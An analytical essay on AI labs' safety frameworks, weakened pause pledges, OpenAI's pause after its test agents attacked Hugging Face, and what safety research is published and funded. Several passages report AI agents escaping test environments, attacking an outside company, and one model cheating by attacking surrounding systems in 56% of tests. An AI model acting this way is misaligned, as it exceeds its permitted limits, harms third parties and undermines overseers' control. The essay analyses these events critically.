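OpenAI sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. In biology, a model has High capability if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known threat. It has Critical capability if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could create a biological threat from start to finish without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with High capability. If a model has Critical capability, OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified what they are.

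OpenAI would rate a model Critical for automated research if it worked as a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months in a row, a new generation of models took a fifth as long to develop as in 2024.

This part of the framework was unfinished from the start. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows labs' safety policies, pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became that capable.

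Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is also high. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress becomes twice as fast as the fastest pace it reached without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause.

In July 2026 Anthropic added that a steady rate of progress would not count as crossing the threshold, even if AI was responsible for much of that progress. For example, if progress would have fallen to half of last year's rate because researchers had used up the easy ideas, but AI tools doubled it again, the overall rate would stay the same and the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may well continue without speeding up. But people could still lose track of how their models work if AI did half the research,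 and many of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed feared both rapid progress and this loss of understanding. Anthropic accepts that adding earlier thresholds might make sense.

Anthropic's safety policy used to have a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy and dropped the threshold. The timing looks suspicious, though a rewrite of that size probably began well before the announcement. Anthropic had also just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, much like the one the old policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

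At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives make the final decision. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, but the company's leaders can reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Anthropic's chief executive decides together with its Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of carrying out the policy. They need approval from the board, and from the trust that chooses most of the board's members, only if they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' AI would be dangerous anyway.

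Until recently, nobody outside the companies could enforce these rules. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a new coding model, and said this may have violated California's new safety law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI denied the accusation. A violation could cost a company millions of dollars, which gives companies a reason to keep their safety commitments but also to word them more vaguely.

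### OpenAI's rule about careless rivals

OpenAI's safety rules allow it to weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability without proper safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

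If OpenAI's filters blocked 95% of dangerous requests about viruses and a rival's blocked 60%, OpenAI could argue for lowering its own rate to 70%. Criminals could already use the rival's model, so the extra danger might be small. But this argument is weaker if some criminals have access only to OpenAI's model, or if the rival later improves its filters. The argument is also weak for misalignment, because a second misaligned system could cause its own disaster however careless the first company was.

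OpenAI made other changes in the same update. It had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk", Fortune (2025) reported. Several safety experts praised the clearer risk categories and the attention to newer dangers, such as AI that can copy itself or evade safeguards, but others had concerns, including Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to stop

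Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, was much stricter. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policy divided AI into safety levels, each with its own safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the right safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The company described the 2024 version as keeping its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model that had passed a threshold to go on sale only if "we have implemented the ASL-3 Required Safeguards", meaning the protections for safety level 3.

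None of these promises depended on what other companies did. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced them with two lists. The first contains what it plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its existing protections against biological weapons. The second contains its recommendations for the whole industry, including most of the demanding safeguards. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

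The company explained that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this situation "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

In the previous section's two-lab example, racing made the world safer only if the rival's AI was more dangerous. To support its argument, Anthropic therefore needs evidence that it is safer than the companies that would overtake it.

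Anthropic still has some promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. All except the weaker promise in the last row of the table apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses its lead |
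| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| At least one competitor can't | No promise to delay |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at the same cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic doesn't list the third situation, which is inferred from what the others leave out. Yet the company gave that situation as its reason for changing the policy. The promise to delay in the first row could be brief. If Anthropic's lead were less than a month, as the forum user CA23 expected, its obligation to delay would end within weeks.

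Conditional promises can be useful in a Stag Hunt, where each lab would be careful if it trusted the others to be. A rival has more reason to adopt safeguards if it believes Anthropic will match them. But each company has to know what the others are doing, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Critics argued that if the promise had always depended on what rivals did, Anthropic could have written that in 2023, instead of letting employees and the public believe that it would stop alone. A pledge to pause is also most useful when competition gives a company a reason to continue, because without such a reason it would hardly need a pledge. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as every company is.

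The new policy improves on the old one in some ways. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, including an overall assessment. If it goes ahead with a model partly because competitors are dangerous anyway, it must explain how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. Outsiders can check these explanations. Under the old policy, a company could have kept its promise by quietly lowering its estimate of the danger.

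### What the Future of Life Institute's experts concluded

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. One of the institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

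The institute grades AI companies twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators. The evidence came from company documents, research papers, test results and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
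|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |

The reviewers gave Anthropic's framework the best grade even though they wanted the company to reverse the February change. This suggests that they graded it against weak competition, although they were supposed to apply absolute standards. They thought the leading companies' frameworks often lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making. They couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

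The institute has its own position on these questions. It organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI, and an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company has endorsed the 2025 statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. The panel also included Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who have both long warned about loss of control. Since individual grades are confidential, readers can't see whether one or two strict reviewers pulled the averages down.

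The finding about pledges relies less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the documents. It is clearly right about Anthropic. For OpenAI, "weakened" is more accurate than "voided", because its framework still had a rule to halt development at the Critical level. Within weeks of the index's publication, OpenAI had to decide how to apply that rule.

### OpenAI's pause after the attack on Hugging Face

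Between 9 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that had been taking a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), they tried about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, but the rest gradually gave them access.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the attack public |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that Astra, an unreleased model, may have Critical hacking ability |
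| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks, and that its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra is Critical, but safe enough to release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several pauses. Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that could run code or reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the other work case by case. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

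OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. This run was for future versions of Astra, so the September release did not depend on restarting it. Smaller-scale training continued throughout under stricter controls. "Pause" therefore fairly describes some projects, but OpenAI never stopped developing frontier AI.

On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability and was pausing only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. It is unclear whether this partial pause satisfied the rule to "halt further development" of a Critical model. The rest of the work could continue if the new controls were good enough for a Critical model. But OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached this level, and it had not yet done so. Axios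 reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was still rewriting the framework eleven days later. OpenAI therefore wrote the standard and judged its own model against it in the same few weeks.

As a precaution, OpenAI separated risky work from the internet and from other internal systems, and expanded its existing checks on models' reasoning and actions to cover more of its training and testing. This monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used to produce their output. At that rate, hardware that could serve 100 customers without monitoring might serve only about 83 with it. OpenAI also wrote that the security work had delayed its research. A company that cared only about speed might have tried to avoid the delays and the extra computing.

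However, OpenAI had commercial reasons to accept them. Breaking into another company can lead to lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of business customers, and a second attack soon after the first would have been much worse. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own technical report found that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. OpenAI announced separately on 20 July, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), that it had suspended internal access to a model for long tasks after its existing tests missed new kinds of failure.

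By 1 September OpenAI thought Astra was ready. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test based on the attack, in which models faced very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the systems around them. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of harmful requests that used tricks to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol.

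These are large improvements, but they don't show that the pause was long enough. OpenAI chose the tests, and it had trained Astra to respect security limits with the Hugging Face attack in mind. A model may do well in situations like the last accident and still behave badly in others. At a refusal rate of 91.5%, an attacker with many different tricks would expect some to work. OpenAI therefore also relied on filters and monitoring, and at first it limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

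Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in August that the company had always said it would act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this as a sign that OpenAI's Astra model was showing misalignment. Two weeks later, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet. Altman's statement and OpenAI's later claim could both be true if training fixed the problem in between, or if Altman was thinking of other models.

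On 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI first announced that Astra might be Critical, the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the release briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The announcements give no original release date, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was delay. The precautions delayed the launch by about three weeks if OpenAI had planned it for mid-August, but may not have delayed it at all if the plan was always September.

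The announcements also leave out the Safety Advisory Group's advice on Astra, so readers can't tell whether the group wanted a longer pause and the leadership refused, or whether everyone agreed. David Robinson complained of rushed launches when he resigned about a month after the release, but his criticism covered several years of work.

It is even harder to know what OpenAI would have done without competitors. It might have kept Astra in testing for another six months, or it might have spent less on safeguards because customers would have had nowhere else to go after an accident. To judge which is more likely, researchers would need internal records showing which options managers considered and how often they mentioned Anthropic or Google when choosing.

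### Limiting a model's hacking ability

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called OpenAI's slowdown of Astra possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model's development because of cybersecurity risks. In April, Anthropic had already responded to the same danger by restricting who could use its Mythos model, rather than slowing its development.

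Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws that the software's makers did not know about. According to the Future of Life Institute, it found thousands of them, in almost every major operating system and browser, sometimes for less than $50 per run. Criminals with such a model could have attacked systems faster than anyone could repair them. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations first, which gave defenders time to fix the flaws.

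Anthropic's framework had little to do with this decision. The July version has no threshold for cyberattacks, and none of the changes Anthropic lists since February removed one. Anthropic could therefore have released the model widely without breaking a threshold in its policy. Its best-known act of restraint in 2026 went beyond its published rules, which is a good reason to judge companies by more than their frameworks.

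In June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with stronger safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. Anthropic thought the model was safe enough for general use but the government disagreed, so in this case a regulator caused the longer delay. By November, Anthropic had made the division between public and restricted models permanent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of one underlying model: Fable, with strong safeguards, for everyone, and Mythos for approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research.

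Restricted release mainly protects against misuse by strangers. It does much less to prevent loss of control, because the developer still has the full model and may use it for its own research. It could also make power concentration worse by giving a few organisations abilities that everyone else lacks. It need not reduce revenue, since a company can sell a safer version to the public and charge selected customers for the stronger one. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, and its *Safety* page shows that it launched a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November.

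The Chinese company Moonshot could not use this method for Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights can run the model privately and remove its safeguards. Moonshot instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

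Moonshot, which competes on test scores, gave up 9.5 points for safety. This is some evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always override safety. But the previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the new one kept more than four-fifths of the improvement. It was somewhat less useful to attackers than it could have been, but still far more capable than its predecessor. After Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, it could no longer withdraw the model if the release turned out to be a mistake.

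### Executives' calls for a slowdown

In mid-2026, within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI also said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would support a pause too. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that these proposals would take effect only if several leading companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to pause first or said what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

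The August events tested this position. Axios reported that while OpenAI was holding back its largest run, Anthropic published a 186-page report saying that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards it described. Axios called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles, since Anthropic had been the more cautious in public. Anthropic may simply have had better safeguards, but its rules also did not require it to pause as OpenAI had. Its promises to delay apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated research, and its broader promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguards doesn't require a delay.

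In September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block dangerous training. A lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning the largest companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

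The companies did not slow their releases while they waited for such laws. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days later, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 in mid-November. The executives had asked for limits that would bind everyone, so these releases weren't strictly hypocritical. But they make the executives' sincerity hard to test, because a chief executive who wanted a worldwide agreement and one who was sure it would never happen could make the same speech and release the same models.

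Steps a company takes alone are more informative. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was letting four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement could expose OpenAI to embarrassing findings that its competitors would avoid, although its value depends on what the assessors are allowed to see and publish.

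Any lab could also adopt Amodei's waiting period without a law. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be several times as long as OpenAI's two-week training pause and about as long as the 67 days between the launches of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. The lab could still sell its new model during the wait, but it couldn't use the model to help with research. If automation speeds up research as much as the labs expect, a competitor that didn't wait could be a generation ahead by the end.

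## What safety research gets published, funded and staffed

Papers, grants and job moves show what safety researchers do, which may differ from what they say they fear. Few papers at the main AI conferences deal directly with weapons, deceptive AI or ways to contain a dangerous system. Companies also publish less than universities about several harms from products already in use. Commercial pressure may be part of the reason, but counts of papers can't show this. Former employees' accounts of companies holding research back are more direct evidence. Outside the labs, Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the money that the main funders expected to give in 2026.

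### What companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or one of six leading American universities. The team searched a public research database for terms such as "language model" and "GPT", and added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. It then used OpenAI models to pick out 1,178 papers about safety or reliability and sort them into eight topics.

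Many papers have authors at several institutions, so the team divided the credit by each institution's share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI was credited with half of the paper and half of its citations. By this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578, but the companies received about 60% of the citations. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

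The companies' most influential safety work was on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, so they did not neglect safety as a whole. Universities were far more prominent in research on bias.

Strauss and colleagues were most critical of the companies' record on what happens after release. They found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers covered high-stakes subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Each subject's share in the table is calculated from their counts.

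| Subject | Company papers | Share of all company papers | University papers | Share of all university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
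| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

The gap between 4% and 6% comes mostly from medicine, misinformation and finance. In proportion to their output, companies published as much as universities on persuasion and audits, and twice as much on errors.

These figures are rough because the team found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. The medical search used the terms "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it could miss a paper about a chatbot giving patients dangerous advice. It could also pick up papers that had nothing to do with risk. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research.

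The 4% figure also doesn't measure research on the catastrophes that divide safety researchers, since none of the eight subjects is biological weapons, loss of control or power concentration. Strauss and colleagues thought that companies paid too much attention to speculative dangers from AI acting on its own, and too little to harm that had already led to lawsuits.

### Which catastrophes appear at the main conferences

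A newer count, Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026), does cover catastrophic risks. It used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. It defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. The number of papers that met this definition rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

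Each of the 2,182 safety papers was assigned one main topic. The table lists some of these topics, and its last column is a rough guide to the dangers each topic concerns.

| Main topic | Papers | Share | Dangers it mostly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% | Misalignment |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% | Misuse and misalignment |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% | Misuse and misalignment |
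| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% | Misuse |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% | Loss of control |
| Policy and governance | 21 | 1.0% | Any, including power concentration |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% | Loss of control |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.5% | Misuse and loss of control |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 2 | 0.1% | Loss of control |
| Biological risk | 1 | Under 0.1% | Misuse |

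Scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biological risk account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Power concentration and automated AI research don't appear as topics. This poorly matches the concerns of the Delphi panel, whose members most often chose weapons and cyberattacks, then power centralization.

The mismatch comes partly from how the papers were sorted. A paper on stopping users from extracting instructions for making a virus would probably count as red-teaming, even if its author cared only about biological weapons. The ten conferences also don't include most of the places where specialists in biology or computer security publish. Company reports, such as Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, don't count either. Because some categories are small, two mislabelled papers could double the figure for control, though they would hardly change the overall pattern.

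Conference incentives may also matter. About 94% of the safety papers used automated measurements, and only about 1% studied people. A researcher can show that a new attack gets past a model's safeguards 80% of the time, and reviewers can compare this with earlier attacks. No similar score exists for how easily a president could use AI to stay in power. A university researcher who needs publications to get a job therefore has a reason to study jailbreaks rather than AI-assisted coups, even without pressure from a company.

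Researchers may also have catastrophe in mind while studying something more manageable. Someone who fears a deceptive AI, for example, might spend years on interpretability, hoping to detect it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared safety and ethics papers and found that only the safety papers used words for catastrophic risks.

Silva and Oduro made their count for a different reason, to argue that the field's idea of catastrophe leaves out severe harm to Black people. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that part of this result was inevitable, because their definitions classed most research on bias as ethics rather than safety. But they also found papers showing that safety measures such as toxicity filters harmed speakers of African American English, and those papers also described the problem as one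 of ethics.

### Whether the topics show a commercial motive

Commercial incentives may explain companies' greater interest in errors. Reducing errors improves the product, while a study of how a chatbot spreads misinformation could bring bad publicity or a lawsuit.

Commercial pressure explains other results less well. Labs did not publish proportionally less than universities on persuasion and flattery, as they should have if they avoided every embarrassing subject. Strauss and colleagues also noted companies' growing interest in whether models have values or consciousness, although few customers are paying for that research. They blamed both commercial incentives and what they called "x-risk" ideology, the belief that unlikely but enormous disasters should come first. A lab whose founders fear rogue AI might study alignment even if it had no competitors.

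Expertise could also explain some of the differences. Universities have medical schools and economists, while labs have the newest models and the computers to run them, so a lab might reasonably leave hospital studies to people who work in hospitals.

Labs may also do research they never publish. Suppose a lab completes ten studies on factual errors and ten on biological weapons. It publishes nine of the studies on errors but only one on weapons, because the others would help an attacker. Nine of its ten published papers would be about errors, although it divided its effort equally. Outsiders counting the papers could not tell whether the lab withheld the weapons studies for security or to protect its share price.

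A comparison with universities may even understate commercial influence. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, argues that industry has drawn academic research towards its own interests through its money, computing power and hiring, though it acknowledges that its account of what shapes research priorities relies heavily on its authors' perceptions. If this account is right, universities are not an independent standard, and similar topics in both places could mean that companies have influenced both. The paper also notes that academics often lack the datasets needed to study malicious users.

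Researchers could better test the commercial explanation with a list of every safety study a lab's staff had proposed, including those managers rejected or kept private. If managers approved most studies of errors but few of persuasion, and gave legal or commercial reasons for their decisions, the case for that explanation would be strong.

### Research that companies have held back

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some papers for six months and to require several approvals before publication. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) says the purpose was to keep its advantage over competitors. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work exposing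 weaknesses in OpenAI's. The claim about OpenAI suggests that Google was not only protecting its own image.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, specified that the six-month delay applied to strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, which do not necessarily include most safety research. When a safety paper about a flaw in a model is delayed, the company could replace the model before the paper appears. OpenAI and Anthropic each released several models in the second half of 2026.

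The best-documented disputes at OpenAI concern economic research. The economist Tom Cunningham left in September 2025. He told colleagues that his team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which drew on reporting by *WIRED*. Other sources told *WIRED* that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about job losses.

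OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should discuss hard subjects but, as a leading developer, was also "expected to take agency for the outcomes". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, the research team's head reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who is known for managing political crises. Researchers working under him might drop an awkward project without being told to.

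Jasmine Sun later reported in *The New York Times*, citing anonymous sources, that Lehane had stopped or sidelined five lines of research. Saunders lists them in *AI Politics 13*: AI's environmental impact, differences in ChatGPT use between men and women, differences in use between cities and the countryside, the chatbot's influence on career choices, and long-run economic forecasts. Lehane said on the record that OpenAI wanted "applied physics, not theoretical physics".

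The anonymous sources also described a rule against publishing about a problem before the company had a solution. This would be sensible for some dangers. Security researchers, for example, often wait for a software maker to fix a flaw before they describe it, because criminals could use the description. But delaying research on job losses would not prevent them, and may leave governments less time to prepare. Saunders compares OpenAI with drug companies, which for decades did not publish failed trials.

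Saunders says Anthropic is more willing to publish unwelcome results. It released research on users who regretted letting Claude make personal decisions for them, and an experiment in which junior engineers who used its coding tool understood their work less well. He adds that Anthropic has built its brand partly on this kind of openness, so it may also have a commercial reason to publish bad news.

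There is less evidence that labs have suppressed research on catastrophic risks. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune about a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish on the risks of AGI, and about the growing influence of the company's communications staff. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, gave a milder explanation when he left that year, saying that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. Cautious review can delay good research even if nobody intends to hide anything.

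OpenAI has also published some damaging findings, including the warning signs it missed before the attack on Hugging Face. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could not have kept the whole story secret. A serious incident that nobody outside the lab knew about would be a better test of whether the lab discloses damaging findings, but outsiders can count such incidents only if the lab reports them.

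Labs can also shape research by moving people. In February 2026, OpenAI dissolved a seven-person team created in 2024 to keep AGI development true to the company's mission of benefiting humanity (Tech Brew, 2026). The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was "wrapping up". The closure might reflect a loss of interest or a finished project.

Commercial pressure can also affect independent auditors. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Reuters reported in October 2026 that the two companies had sought control over what these auditors publish, which the companies defended as protection for trade secrets.

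### Who pays for research outside the labs

Philanthropists pay for much of the safety research done outside companies. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, compares 13 of the main funders. Manifund is itself one of the smaller ones.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
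| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |

Together these funders gave about $570 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 54%, but is still four times the next largest funder's. These totals are approximate because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice, and because Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 is for catastrophic risks in general.

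Funding is also more concentrated than the list suggests. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided the rest.

Reliance on one donor can affect an organisation even if the donor never interferes. The *Funders* page of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, lists grants from Coefficient of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI would find it hard to replace that much money. FAR AI has spread this risk across more donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR AI secured over $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and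 others, including the AI Safety Fund, which belongs to an industry group of frontier labs.

Direct grants from labs are small by comparison. The AI Safety Fund began in 2023 with just over $10 million and now seems to be closing. Google DeepMind joined four other funders in offering up to $10 million for research on how multiple AI systems interact. Nvidia, which sells chips to the labs, promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years.

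Governments also fund safety research, sometimes together with companies. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million from backers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. In the United States, two government science agencies run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million per project for work on interpretability, control and related subjects.

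The OpenAI Foundation could become the largest funder tied to a lab. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's AI safety grants. Manifund estimated that the foundation would give $250 million in 2026, but by November it had not published a list of these grants. Its priorities are protection against biological threats and cyberattacks, AI model safety, and AI's effects on young people.

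Most of these would be worth funding no matter who owned the shares. But the foundation would lose a lot of money if governments stopped OpenAI from training larger models, so it has a reason to prefer vaccines to campaigns for a pause. Tallinn's very different priorities include speed limits on AI development, committees with the power to veto it, and off-switches. If every safety donor held a large stake in a lab, researchers working on such restrictions might struggle to find support.

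Some funders have rules against this kind of conflict. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient sometimes invests in AI companies, but by default it gives the shares to a malaria charity so that it won't profit from the policies it supports. Personal connections are harder to avoid. Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith, for example, worked at Coefficient before they joined Anthropic.

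Independent donors also put pressure on researchers. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant because it objected to the recipient's public statements. The organisation that runs the fund says it does not want to support work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. A researcher who leaves a lab to speak freely may still have to consider what a funder will think.

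Donors' beliefs also influence which dangers researchers study. About 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 money went to AI and about 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Macroscopic concentrates on the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between them and preventing misuse. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which a German investor launched in September with €50 million, lists power concentration as a danger alongside weapons and loss of control. It is one of the few funders of work on power concentration, which conferences and company frameworks largely ignore.

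### Pay, shares and computing power

Some jobs outside the labs pay well. The organisation behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund advertised engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000, and Schmidt Sciences offered fellows in its AI institute $160,000. Labs can offer shares on top of a salary. Nolan compared elite AI researchers' pay to that of professional athletes and wrote that shares could make some early employees billionaires.

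Suppose two researchers each earn $300,000, one at a lab and the other at a nonprofit. The lab researcher also receives shares worth $1 million, which would be worth $3 million if the company tripled in value. The nonprofit could try to match her pay with a larger salary, but it would have to raise that money every year.

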